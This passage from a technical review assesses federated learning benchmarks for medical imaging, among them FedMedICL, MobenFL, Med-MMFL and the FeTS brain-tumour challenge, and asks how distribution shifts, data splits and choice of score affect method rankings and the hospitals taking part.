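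FedMedICL attributes the poor results of SWAD and CRT to training time. SWAD needs many steps before its average of past parameters becomes useful, and CRT's two stages are awkward when hospitals exchange models every five steps. Both problems could arise without any distribution shift. *FedProIn* (2026) also trains a ResNet-18 on HAM10000 with ten simulated hospitals, but each hospital makes five full passes over its data per round, processing about 3,500 images on average, compared with 50 in FedMedICL.

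The benchmark's short training is partly justified, because a hospital whose patients change with the seasons needs a method that adapts quickly. But a season lasts three months, which is enough time to go through a few hundred images many times. Repeating the comparison with longer training would show whether SWAD and CRT improve.

The choice of score also matters, because LTR accuracy favours class balancing and MEDFAIR reports AUC instead. Alhamoud and colleagues defend LTR accuracy with the example of hospitals training alone on HAM10000. Their models had an AUC far above their LTR accuracy because they predicted the most common diagnosis too often. Such models would be of little use as trained, but a hospital can adjust the threshold afterwards.

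CRT is the best evidence that the score doesn't fully explain class balancing's lead. CRT's second stage is class-balanced, so it should benefit from the score about as much, yet it still lost to class balancing on five datasets. The score may well explain why class balancing beat SWAD, MixUp and replay, but CRT's losses need another explanation, and short training is a plausible one.

Because FedMedICL uses only FedAvg's averaging rule, its results don't show whether class balancing would also beat FedProx, SCAFFOLD or FedBN. Keeping the rule fixed makes the comparison between local methods cleaner, and with only five local steps per round, there may be little client drift for FedProx or SCAFFOLD to correct. Still, a local method that works well with one averaging rule may not work well with another. *Understanding the Impact of Client Heterogeneity on Ordinal Classification* tests such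 combinations for diseases graded by severity. It runs FedAvg and three alternatives, including FedProx, with methods that use the order of the grades, while making the hospitals increasingly different.

The most direct evidence on combined shifts comes from outside federated learning, and it goes partly against the inference. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained more than 100,000 models to compare 26 methods under three types of shift, separately and together. In the first type, the label correlates with an irrelevant attribute in training but not in testing, as when every square in the training images is red. In the second, some attribute values are rare in training, and in the third, some are missing altogether.

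Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. The hardest single shift was the misleading link between label and attribute, and adding a second shift to it barely lowered accuracy. But a method that helped with one type of shift also tended to help with the others, so results from single shifts were a reasonable guide to the rest.

Like FedMedICL, Jeon and colleagues found that simple methods can outperform more specialised ones. On the datasets where they controlled the shifts, a plain ResNet-18 averaged 62.4% accuracy and methods designed to protect the worst-off group averaged 61.6%, while simple random alterations of the training images raised the average to 69.8%. Most of these datasets contain images of drawn shapes, objects, faces or clothes, and none of the data arrive over time, so results could differ in medical federations. For now, the evidence that combining shifts changes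 how methods rank comes from FedMedICL's comparison with earlier benchmarks, which also differ from it in training and scoring.

### Switching the shifts on one at a time

To find out whether shifts interact, researchers would have to run the same methods with each shift alone, with both and with neither. Let $S_{11}$ be a method's score with both shifts, $S_{10}$ and $S_{01}$ its scores with only one, and $S_{00}$ its score with none. The interaction is

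$$I = S_{11} - S_{10} - S_{01} + S_{00}.$$

It is zero if the losses from the two shifts simply add up, and negative if the combination does more harm than that. The following scores are invented to show what would support the team's inference:

| LTR accuracy | No shift | Ages differ between hospitals | Ages change over time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class balancing | 76% | 74% | 73% | 71% |
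| SWAD | 80% | 77% | 75% | 64% |

The interaction is zero for class balancing and −8 points for SWAD. SWAD scores above class balancing under either shift alone but below it under both together, so choosing a method from a benchmark with only one shift would lead to the wrong choice when both are present. If SWAD instead scored below class balancing in all four columns, the cause would have to be something the columns share, such as short training or the choice of score. FedMedICL's main experiment includes only the last column.

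Label shift is harder to switch on and off, because disease rates depend on patients' ages. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 2% of patients under 60 and 12% of older ones, the age mix alone gave one hospital a prevalence of 4% and the other 10%. An experimenter could choose patients so that both hospitals have a prevalence of 7%, but the rate among patients under 60, which had been 2% at both, would then be 3.5% at the first hospital and 1.4% at the second.

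A cleaner approach is to control the parts of the joint distribution directly: the mix of ages $P(a)$, the disease rate at each age $P(y \mid a)$, and the images $P(x \mid y, a)$. Subbaswamy and Adams (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, do this when testing a finished model. The user chooses which conditional distributions may change, for example letting clinical practice change while the patient population stays the same. The method then estimates from the existing test data how badly the model could do under such a change.

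A federated experiment could compare two conditions. In the first, the hospitals would have different age mixes but the same disease rate at each age, which would produce the example's prevalences of 4% and 10%. In the second, the hospitals would have the same age mix, and different disease rates within each age group would produce the same two prevalences. If a method's performance fell equally in both conditions, prevalence would probably explain the drop. If it fell more when the ages differed, the age mix itself would also matter.

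Turning three factors (ages, disease rates and change over time) on or off gives eight conditions. Testing two methods with five random seeds each would take 80 runs, or 80 days on one graphics processor for a dataset the size of CheXpert. That is about three and a half times the total computing FedMedICL used, though smaller datasets would need far less. Every condition should use the same test patients so that differences in patient mix don't affect the comparison.

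Hospitals' own records could help decide which experimental conditions are worth running. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* proposes statistical tests of independence for this purpose. If disease rates differ between hospitals overall but not among patients of the same age, the hospitals differ in their age mix. However, a test with few patients can easily miss a real difference.

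### Reruns and related work since 2024

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no rerun of FedMedICL by another team, with or without pretrained foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for use in many tasks. One of FedMedICL's two lead authors later included it as one of four contributions in a dissertation, *Efficient Machine Learning for Scientific and Medical Applications* (Ghunaim, 2026), which describes it as a way to study adaptation to changing medical data.

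The closest related experiment, in *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026), also uses CheXpert. It divides the dataset's patients among four simulated hospitals with different mixes of cases. The hospitals label six findings in the first task, eight in the second and ten in the third, and they can train only on recent images.

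The team combined two protections against forgetting. The first is elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2.$$

Here $w_i^*$ is a parameter's value after the previous task, and $F_i$ estimates how much the old diagnoses depend on that parameter. The penalty resembles the one in FedProx, except that it penalizes changes to important parameters more heavily. The second protection is a form of replay without images. For each diagnosis, each hospital stores up to 20 of the network's internal representations, called prototypes, along with the outputs they produced, and trains the last layer to keep producing those outputs.

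| Method | Mean AUC | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg on recent images only | 0.804 | 0.097 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 0.850 | 0.038 |
| With prototypes | 0.843 | 0.041 |
| With both | 0.862 | 0.020 |
| With both and moderate privacy noise | 0.859 | 0.022 |
| FedAvg with access to all past images | 0.868 | 0.012 |

Forgetting is the drop in AUC from a task's best score to its final one, averaged over the two earlier tasks. Adding this drop back to the final scores gives a rough estimate of how well each method had learned the three tasks before any forgetting. If the tasks count equally, the estimate is 0.869 for FedAvg on recent images and 0.875 with both protections. The protections therefore don't seem to have slowed the learning of new findings, unlike replay in the COVID-19 simulation. The version with moderate privacy noise also did better than plain FedAvg on X-rays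 from a different hospital, with an AUC of 0.820 against 0.784.

These results make the conflict between learning and remembering look less inevitable, but they don't contradict FedMedICL. In Sinhal and colleagues' experiment, new tasks add labels, but none simulates a disease spreading to 90% of a hospital's cases. They also didn't test class balancing or report a range of results over repeated runs.

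Another way to limit forgetting is to use a pretrained network. In *Improving Learning of New Diseases through Knowledge-Enhanced Initialization for Federated Adapter Tuning*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep a large pretrained image network fixed and train a small add-on, or adapter, for each new disease. An adapter can be less than 1% of the network's size, so a hospital can keep all its old ones, and learning a new disease doesn't overwrite them. To give each new adapter a good start, their method, FedKEI, builds its starting point from adapters that all the hospitals trained earlier.

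On skin images from four public datasets, including HAM10000, FedKEI reached a mean AUC of 0.865 over five successive tasks. Randomly initialized adapters reached 0.836, and two methods designed to prevent forgetting reached 0.833 and 0.836. The gap was wider on the last task, where FedKEI scored 0.805 and randomly initialized adapters scored 0.710. But each task only involves deciding whether an image shows the newest disease or one of the earlier ones. A clinic that doesn't know what a patient has would need to combine the outputs of several adapters, and Peng and colleagues' scores don't measure how well that works.

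Pretraining could also change which methods perform best. Jeon and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on three real-world datasets, including one of tumour slides from several hospitals. Trained from scratch, the transformer scored 50.6% and ResNet-18 scored 53.9%. With pretraining, the transformer reached 70.9% and ResNet-18 61.6%. FedMedICL's paper doesn't mention whether its ResNet-18 started from pretrained parameters. But GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model now several generations old, classified only 58% of the tumour images correctly when used without further training, where guessing would give about 50%.

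Researchers have also begun to build patient demographics and time into the training method. *Personalized Longitudinal Medical Report Generation via Temporally-Aware Federated Adaptation* (2026) adjusts adapters to each patient's demographics and weights hospitals' updates according to when they were made. The system writes medical reports, so its scores aren't comparable with FedMedICL's. It still bears on the problem of separating shifts, because the patient profiles it learned were ordered by age but also reflected which of the five sites a patient came from, even though the system wasn't trained to tell the sites apart.

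## What other imaging benchmarks test and leave out

Before FedMedICL, the main benchmarks compared either patient groups or hospitals. MEDFAIR (2022) pools its medical images and scores each model separately for patient groups, such as those defined by age or sex. In its experiments, methods designed for fairness did not do significantly better than ordinary training. SubpopBench (2023) also pools its data, only some of which is medical. It showed that methods for protecting subgroups help with some types of shift but not others.

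FLamby (2022) has seven medical datasets, each divided by the real sites its data came from, according to *Med-MMFL* (Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues, 2026). It has no simulated splits, so researchers can't use it to vary one difference between sites at a time.

Newer benchmarks cover many more methods and organs. They create differences between clients in different ways, which affects which methods do best.

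### Splitting a dataset by diagnosis

A common way to simulate hospitals is random label skew. For each diagnosis $c$, the experimenter draws the shares that $K$ hospitals receive from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$(p_{c,1}, \dots, p_{c,K}) \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha, \dots, \alpha).$$

Each hospital gets a share of $1/K$ on average, and the standard deviation of a share is

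$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{1}{K}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)}{K\alpha+1}}.$$

With five hospitals, the average share is 20%. Its standard deviation is 2 percentage points at $\alpha=100$, 21 points at $\alpha=0.5$ and 33 points at $\alpha=0.1$. For 1,000 healthy and 100 ill patients with one image each, a draw at $\alpha=0.5$ could look like this:

| Hospital | Share of healthy | Share of ill | Healthy | Ill | Prevalence |
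|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 3% | 450 | 3 | 0.7% |
| B | 5% | 52% | 50 | 52 | 51% |
| C | 30% | 10% | 300 | 10 | 3.2% |
| D | 2% | 25% | 20 | 25 | 56% |
| E | 18% | 10% | 180 | 10 | 5.3% |

These prevalences vary far more than the 2% to 10% possible in the earlier FedMedICL example. But the draw sets only how many ill patients each hospital gets. Those patients are picked at random, so their ages and scanners differ between hospitals only by chance. This is label shift alone, so correcting scores for prevalence should work.

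MobenFL, presented in *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (Mao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), compares 20 algorithms on 22 datasets covering 12 organs. It divides each dataset among five simulated hospitals, once evenly and once using a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha=0.5$. The paper describes drawing each hospital's mix of diagnoses, rather than how each diagnosis is split across hospitals. Under that description, $\alpha=1$ makes every possible mix equally likely, including very uneven ones, although the paper suggests that it gives equal classes.

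Label skew lowered the algorithms' average accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on knee X-rays, 17.6 on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, 6.1 on skin lesions and 2.2 on breast tissue. The change wasn't statistically significant for three of the 12 organs.

Accuracy can be misleading on some of these datasets because most images belong to one class. In ISIC 2020, only 584 of 33,126 skin images show a melanoma, so a model that calls every lesion benign is 98.2% accurate. FedProx had the best accuracy in MobenFL, which was also 98.2%, but its AUC of 0.85 is better evidence that it had learned to recognise melanomas. On HAM10000, average accuracy under label skew was 69.6%, only slightly better than labelling every image a harmless mole, which would be right about two thirds of the time.

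One MobenFL dataset has 100,000 images of bowel tissue from just 86 patients. Mao and colleagues use 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing, but they don't mention keeping each patient's images in the same set. Some of the accuracies above 97% on this dataset may therefore come from testing on patients whose images were also used for training.

Chhetri and colleagues' benchmark, Med-MMFL, combines images with other data such as written reports, heart traces and blood tests. It runs six algorithms on five datasets, for tasks ranging from outlining brain tumours to answering questions about pathology images. On chest X-rays, label skew did not visibly harm FedAvg. With three hospitals, its AUC was 0.830 for an even split, 0.838 at $\alpha=0.8$ and 0.841 at $\alpha=0.2$.

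One reason may be that an X-ray can show several findings. Chhetri and colleagues randomly draw each finding's split across hospitals separately, and when an image has more than one finding, the last one processed determines its hospital. The mix of findings may therefore differ less between hospitals than $\alpha$ suggests. Pooled training reached 0.924, so federation reduced performance much more than label skew did.

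### Keeping real site boundaries

Splitting data by its real source preserves differences between clients that a random split removes. Hwang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Practical Utility of Federated Learning in the Medical Domain*, treated each of five skin-image collections as a client. FedAvg's average AUC was 0.882, but it scored 0.968 on the images from Vienna and 0.764 on those from Brazil. The Brazilian images are smartphone photographs, so appearance shift probably contributed to the gap, although the diagnoses and the number of images also differed.

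MobenFL includes the same Brazilian collection in its "cross-device" test but trains a separate federation on each dataset, so no shared model is trained on both smartphone photographs from one hospital and clinical images from another.

FL-MedSegBench, by Zhu and colleagues, mixes data from different devices. Its clients are real institutions, groups of images from particular scanners, or whole source datasets, and it reports a Dice score for every client. These scores show that federation can help one small client and harm another. On prostate MRI, the client with the fewest images scored 0.62 when it trained alone and 0.78 with FedAvg. On a collection of 196 bowel-polyp images, the score fell from 0.72 alone to 0.50 with FedAvg. Shiranthika and Saeedi found a similar loss on a 196-image polyp dataset, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

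The right method reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. On the polyp collection, FedBN reached 0.60 and Ditto 0.68.

In *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026) test the effect of differences in how hospitals outline the same image, which FedMedICL leaves out. They train models on outlines from a single rater or from software, and test them against a consensus or an expert's outline. Their six datasets each have three to five clients, split by scanner maker or hospital, by the rater who drew the outlines, or at random.

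One benchmark compares FedAvg with four methods for handling noisy labels in four situations: all labels are clean, all are noisy, some hospitals have only noisy labels, or every hospital has some noisy labels. FedSelect performed best overall, but FedAvg was still competitive. FedSelect uses the course of training to estimate which images are useful, then selects images and weights hospitals accordingly.

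When some hospitals' data is entirely noisy, results are hard to compare across datasets because the hospitals differ in size. Making two of four hospitals noisy affects 29% of the lung scans but 69% of the breast scans. A method could seem better at handling noise in the lung data because the noise affects a smaller share of the scans.

The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, the subject of *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, also aims to compare methods across international sites.

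### Changing the data over time

None of these benchmarks trains models on data that change over time. *HERO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does, but it contains no medical images. It mainly uses everyday photographs, and its wider collection adds drawings, news articles, citation networks and molecules. It is still useful here because it comes close to the experiment that FedMedICL lacks, in which researchers switch the shifts on one at a time.

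In HERO's main tests, each task adds new classes. The setting $\alpha$ controls how unevenly each task's images are split among clients, and $\rho$ controls how much the order of the tasks differs between clients. Changing $\rho$ only reorders the tasks, so each client keeps its own images.

Nguyen and colleagues also measure the skew that each $\alpha$ produces, on a scale where 0 means identical class mixes. The skew was 0.01 at $\alpha=100$, 0.03 at $\alpha=10$ and 0.31 at $\alpha=0.1$. This check is worth copying because $\alpha=10$ and $\alpha=100$ produce almost the same data despite the tenfold difference.

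The table shows the average change over ten methods on the CIFAR-100 photographs, compared with an easy setting that has almost no skew and one shared order:

| Percentage points | Uneven data only | Different task orders only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | −7.4 | −8.6 | −11.7 |
| Accuracy of the worst 10% of clients | −11.4 | −8.2 | −16.8 |
| Forgetting | +8.8 | +11.5 | +14.0 |

The two shifts together did more harm than either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. For final accuracy, the interaction defined earlier is $-11.7+7.4+8.6=+4.3$ points, so on average the shifts didn't make each other worse. This may be because some methods had little accuracy left to lose. Hospitals' patients also differ in ways that photographs can't represent.

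The ranking did change, however. FedCBDR scored highest in the easy setting, with 53.9% against 50.7% for another method, TagFed. FedCBDR combines replay with class balancing, much like the combination that FedMedICL did not test. With strong skew and different task orders, TagFed led by 42.8% to 39.7%, and by 35.9% to 31.9% among the worst 10% of clients. Combining replay with balancing therefore looks promising, but it may work better when hospitals' patients change at the same time than when they change at different times.

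### Which benchmarks combine the shifts

The table compares FedMedICL with the 2026 benchmarks. "Set" means the researchers control a shift, and "natural" means the shift may already exist across the sites but nobody controls it.

| Benchmark | Label | Appearance | Demographic | Temporal | Sites | Worst site reported | Patient groups reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMedICL | By-product of patient mix; set for COVID-19 | By-product only | Set | Set | Simulated | No | No |
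| MobenFL | Set | No | No | No | Simulated | In some tests | No |
| Med-MMFL | Set | Natural in one split | Natural in one split | No | Mostly simulated | No | No |
| FL-MedSegBench | Natural | Natural | Natural | No | Real sites, devices or source datasets | Yes | No |
| Label-noise suite | Natural | Natural | Natural | No | Real and simulated | No, averages over clients | No |
| HERO (no medical images) | Set | No | No | Set | Simulated | Worst 10% of clients | No |

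Only FedMedICL deliberately combines label, demographic and temporal shift. Med-MMFL splits one dataset by patient and admission records, but the patients in that dataset don't change over time. Two specialised benchmarks cover gaps in the table. MedFL-Stress controls appearance shift, and FairFedMed reports results by patient group.

HERO's design could help fill the largest gap. It already has a mode in which the possible answers stay fixed while the inputs change from task to task. If researchers used a medical dataset and made each age group a task, they could vary the order in which hospitals encounter the age groups without changing which patients each hospital has.

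### Why rankings change with the split

The best evidence that the split matters comes from Med-MMFL's brain-tumour scans, because Chhetri and colleagues divided the same dataset among five clients in four ways. One split follows the five centres that supplied the scans. The others group scans by the proportions of tumour tissue and spread these groups evenly or unevenly. The table gives the Dice scores:

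| Method | Real centres | Even split | $\alpha=0.8$ | $\alpha=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedNova | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.836 |
| m-MOON | 0.824 | 0.797 | 0.804 | 0.813 |
| FedAvg | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.803 | 0.812 |
| FedProx | 0.813 | 0.797 | 0.805 | 0.811 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.794 | 0.806 |
| CreamMFL | 0.789 | 0.771 | 0.801 | 0.748 |

FedNova, which corrects for hospitals taking different numbers of local steps, leads in all three simulated splits, but m-MOON is slightly ahead at the real centres. m-MOON keeps each hospital's internal image features close to those of the shared model, which may matter more when the images come from different scanners. However, m-MOON's lead is only 0.003 over three runs and could easily be chance. FedNova's lead in the simulated splits may come partly from tuning, since only FedNova used a different optimiser and a separately tuned learning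 rate.

Five of the six methods scored higher at the real centres than on the even split. A benchmark can make its hospitals more different without making the task harder, so $\alpha$ isn't a reliable measure of difficulty.

How well FedBN works also depends on the type of shift. It does well in FL-MedSegBench, where clients often use different devices and local normalisation can correct for the differences. In MobenFL, every hospital's images come from the same source. Under label skew, a hospital's local statistics mainly reflect its unusual mix of diagnoses, and correcting for them can remove useful information.

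MobenFL's blood-cell results are weak evidence for this explanation. FedBN was 10 points more accurate than FedAvg with an even split and 9 points less accurate under label skew, a reversal that fits the explanation. But with an even split, all hospitals have nearly the same statistics, so the two methods should perform about equally. The 10-point gap suggests that chance or unstable training had a large effect on the results.

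Method rankings can also depend on whose images are in the test set. In FL-MedSegBench, each client tests on its own held-out images, which favours methods that adapt to local conditions. Med-MMFL sets aside one common test set before dividing the data among clients, so methods don't gain this advantage by adapting to one hospital.

External tests can change the ranking again. Zhu and colleagues tested seven methods that produce a single shared model on five datasets from outside the federation. FedLWS, which adjusts how the server combines each layer, was best on three of them. On one set of retinal images it scored 0.72, compared with 0.64 for FedAvg, but on an outside set of polyp images it scored 0.21, compared with 0.72 for FedAvg. A hospital that chose FedLWS for its average performance could get a model that hardly works on its own images.

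### Do simple baselines hold up?

FedAvg usually does well on average scores. In Med-MMFL it came first in 6 of 25 settings, just behind FedProx with 7. All seven of FedProx's wins came in the 16 settings with skewed data, but some were by tiny margins, such as 51.5 to 51.4 over FedAvg. Hwang and colleagues found that simple algorithms tended to beat more sophisticated ones, and *Federated Learning for Medical Image Classification* (2025) concluded that many optimisation methods may underperform on medical images. In MobenFL, six of the more specialised methods, including FedBN, generally did worse than FedAvg under label skew.

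FedAvg is a weaker choice when sites differ greatly or data arrive in stages. For Alzheimer's disease in MobenFL, its accuracy ranged from 63% to 82% across the five clients, while HarmoFL, which adjusts images towards a common style, exceeded 85% at every client. In HERO's easy setting, FedAvg's accuracy was 37.4%, only about three points above clients that trained alone and 16 points below the best method. It fell to 22.7% in the hardest setting.

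Class balancing is the strongest simple method in FedMedICL, but the newer benchmarks don't show whether it works outside FedMedICL. MobenFL, Med-MMFL, FL-MedSegBench and the label-noise suite don't include it, and HERO tests it only in combination with replay. FedAvg is the only federated method common to FedMedICL and these five benchmarks.

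## Studies on data from separate hospitals and in working federations

A hospital considering joining a federation needs to know whether the shared model will do better on its patients than a model it could train alone. A hospital outside the federation needs to know whether the shared model will work on its patients at all. To answer both questions, researchers have to train a separate model for each hospital and keep at least one hospital out of the federation, and few studies do both.

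### What participants and outsiders gain

*Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues, 2023) did both in a simulated federation with 612,444 chest X-rays. The five clients were public collections from Vietnam (VinDr-CXR), Spain (PadChest) and three American institutions (ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR). The models had to recognise six abnormalities, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, and X-rays with no abnormality. The table gives the mean AUC over these seven labels for a ResNet-50, a deeper version of the network in FedMedICL.

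| Test collection | Its training images | Trained alone | Federated, taking part | Federated, left out | Best single outside source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 15,000 | 0.887 | 0.944 | 0.870 | 0.869 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 86,524 | 0.774 | 0.797 | 0.739 | 0.740 |
| PadChest | 88,480 | 0.883 | 0.893 | 0.828 | 0.824 |
| CheXpert | 128,356 | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.745 | 0.765 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 170,153 | 0.828 | 0.827 | 0.766 | 0.769 |

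Joining the federation raised the AUC by 0.057 for the smallest collection and made no real difference for the two largest. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet, joining lowered the AUC for MIMIC-CXR by 0.006. The p-values come from resampling the test images, so they don't reflect how much the scores would vary if the team retrained the models.

The last two columns show results for models trained only on images from other collections. In the "left out" column, the federated model learned from 15,000 images from each of the other four collections. In the last column, each model learned from 60,000 images from a single outside source, so the total was the same. At every collection, a model trained on the collection's own images beat the federated model trained without them, by 0.017 to 0.063. At the Vietnamese hospitals, training on 15,000 local images worked better than training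 on 60,000 from elsewhere.

Training on varied sources helped outside hospitals only a little, with the federated model's AUC 0.001 to 0.016 above the average for models trained on a single source of the same size. The federated model's main advantage is that an outside hospital doesn't have to guess which single source would suit it. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used all the available images, the federated model beat all the single-source models on every left-out collection, but it also had more training images than any of them.

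A single source clearly beat the equal-sized federation in one case, when a model trained on MIMIC-CXR scored 0.765 on CheXpert, against 0.745 for the federated model. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that this is because the same software labelled both collections from radiologists' written reports. This is plausible, since a model trained on one collection learns how the software labels X-rays, which helps it match the other collection's test labels. But these two collections also have the largest shares of X-rays taken from front to back, as is usual for patients too ill to stand: 84.5% in CheXpert and 58.2% in MIMIC-CXR, compared with 40% or less in the others. The model may have transferred well because the patients and images were similar, regardless of how they were labelled.

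### Which hospitals lose from joining

In *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis*, Lotfinia, Tayebiarasteh and colleagues (2025) replaced MIMIC-CXR with a Vietnamese collection of 9,125 X-rays from children with a median age of two years. The other four collections contain 398,523 X-rays, mostly from adults. The federation was again simulated. All five collections shared only two labels, pneumonia and "no finding", and the table gives the mean AUC for these two labels.

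| Collection | Trained alone | Federated | Federated, with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.767 | 0.774 | 0.786 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.912 | 0.937 | 0.944 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.692 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| PadChest | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.858 |
| CheXpert | 0.810 | 0.793 | 0.803 |

Ordinary federated training improved performance on the two smallest adult collections and reduced it on CheXpert, the largest (p<0.001). The small drop on PadChest could be due to chance (p=0.063). On the children's X-rays, the mean AUC rose slightly but not significantly (p=0.242), although the paper's abstract describes performance as degraded. This mean combines a gain on pneumonia, from 0.800 to 0.824, with a smaller drop on "no finding".

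CheXpert's loss came entirely from pneumonia, where the AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.716. Its score for "no finding" stayed at 0.870. CheXpert's pneumonia score also fell in the 2023 study, by 0.019 with the same type of network, but gains on other labels offset the loss. Pneumonia labels are hard to standardise because they depend partly on how radiologists word their reports. Both studies counted CheXpert's "uncertain" cases as negative, while in the Vietnamese collections radiologists decided each case from the image. Labelling differences could explain the larger loss in 2025, since MIMIC-CXR, the only partner dataset labelled by the same software, was no longer in the federation.

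The averaging rule is another possible cause. Lotfinia and colleagues weighted all five clients equally, whereas FedAvg weights them by size. CheXpert therefore had 20% of the weight despite supplying 39% of the training images, and the children's collection had the same weight with 2% of the images. Repeating the experiment with FedAvg weights would show how much of the loss came from this choice.

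The last column shows the effect of starting from DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on 142 million images without labels, instead of a network pretrained on labelled photographs. Among the federated models, this change added 0.004 to 0.013 at each collection, and CheXpert's remaining deficit was no longer clearly more than chance (p=0.052).

Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that starting from DINOv2 lets children's hospitals benefit from federation with adult ones. But the comparison behind this claim changes both the starting point and the use of federation, because the models trained alone didn't start from DINOv2. A children's hospital might have gained just as much by training alone from DINOv2. The study also included no test on a hospital outside the federation, so its results apply only to participating hospitals.

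As with the chest X-rays, hospitals with fewer images tended to gain more from federated training in *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation*, a simulation in which models measured angles of the lower spine and pelvis. Two hospitals with few images had mean errors of 11.1° and 16.5° on one angle when they trained alone, and 5.4° and 6.9° with FedAvg. At two larger hospitals, the error fell only from 5.9° to 5.1° and from 6.5° to 4.9°. The errors varied greatly between patients, with a standard deviation of 16.3° for the worst local model.

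### The brain-tumour federation and its challenge

The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative, or FeTS, linked 71 clinical sites around the world to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports on this federation, and *OpenFL* describes the software it used. Denissen and colleagues describe brain-tumour outlining as the main area where groups have managed to run real federations, and note that access to more data improved the models there.

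The initiative also led to a competition with two tasks, which *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes. The first task compared ways of combining hospitals' models in a simulation on one machine, using 1,251 patients' scans grouped by the 23 sites they came from. The organisers based the simulated duration of each round on times measured in the real federation. Teams could change the averaging rule, the choice of hospitals in each round and two training settings, but not the network or the local optimiser. FedMedICL did the reverse, keeping the averaging rule fixed and varying the local training.

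Seven teams entered in 2022. The organisers retrained every entry after splitting the largest site into seven, for a total of 29 sites, and tested the resulting models on 570 patients. Six teams kept a weighted average like FedAvg's but included other terms in the weights, such as a hospital's recent validation loss or how far its model lay from the average. The three best entries multiplied these terms together, the next three added them, and the one that abandoned weighted averaging came last.

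These results are hard to turn into advice for hospitals. A third of each team's ranks depended on how quickly its model learned, so the winning model didn't necessarily produce the best outlines. The winning team chose the six largest sites for training, which may have left the other 23 sites' images unused. A model trained this way could work well for the average patient but poorly at a small hospital with unusual scans, and the ranking did not include worst-client performance.

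For the second task, the organisers sent 41 finished models to 32 institutions on six continents, where the models outlined tumours in 2,625 patients. Twenty-four of the institutions had contributed no training data. The best models scored similarly within an institution, but their scores varied far more between institutions. The top model's median Dice was above 0.9 at most institutions, better than the agreement of about 0.83 between human raters. It was clearly lower at a few institutions, and the model failed on some patients even at institutions with good medians.

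All 41 models learned from pooled data. The task therefore shows that site differences remain after pooling, even with a large and varied training set, but not whether federated training would have made them larger or smaller. The failures occurred both at institutions that had supplied training images and at those that had not. Only one entry included a step meant to adapt it to new sites, which recalculated its batch-normalisation statistics on the test images, and that entry ranked ninth.

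Errors in the reference outlines caused some of the low scores. One of the organisers inspected the outlines for 1,201 patients from 16 institutions and found major errors in 125 of them, or 10.4%. Some outlines were empty or crudely drawn, and some belonged to duplicate or badly processed scans. In another 43 cases, the outline wrongly included blood, which can look like active tumour. The organisers left the 125 cases out of their final analysis, which did not change the results significantly.

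The errors were concentrated where a strong model and the reference disagreed. The fifth of patients with the lowest Dice scores had 54.4% of all the major errors. About 68 of these 240 patients (28%) had faulty outlines, compared with 6% of the rest. When a strong model appears to fail, there is therefore a substantial chance that the reference is wrong.

The reference outlines could also make models look better than they were. Doctors at the federation's sites produced them by correcting outlines from an ensemble of existing models, which had been trained on the same public collection as the competing models. If a doctor missed an error that these models tend to make, a competing model that made the same error would be scored as correct.

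### Three hospitals outline multiple sclerosis lesions

*Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* (Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues, 2025) reports training over a working network in which each site kept its own data. The three sites held 512 annotated MRI cases in total. Site A held scans from a trial sponsored by the drug company Roche, and sites B and C were academic centres in Switzerland and Germany. Training ran for 50 rounds of FedAvg.

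| | Training cases | Test cases | Median lesion volume | Federated Dice (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 105 | 44 | 4.5 cm³ | 0.80 ± 0.07 |
| Site B | 247 | 78 | 4.9 cm³ | 0.71 ± 0.15 |
| Site C | 28 | 10 | 2.5 cm³ | 0.66 ± 0.16 |

A model trained only at site A reached a Dice score of 0.88 there, 0.08 higher than the federated model, a difference far beyond what chance would explain. The federated model found more of the lesion tissue (89% against 85%), but only 74% of the tissue it marked was lesion, compared with 90% for the local model.

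Nobody trained local models at sites B and C, because that would have required machine-learning expertise at each site, and privacy rules prevented a pooled model. We therefore don't know whether the shared model helped these two hospitals. Hindawi and colleagues present the scores at B and C as a test of generalisation across sites, but both sites contributed training data, so this is not an external test.

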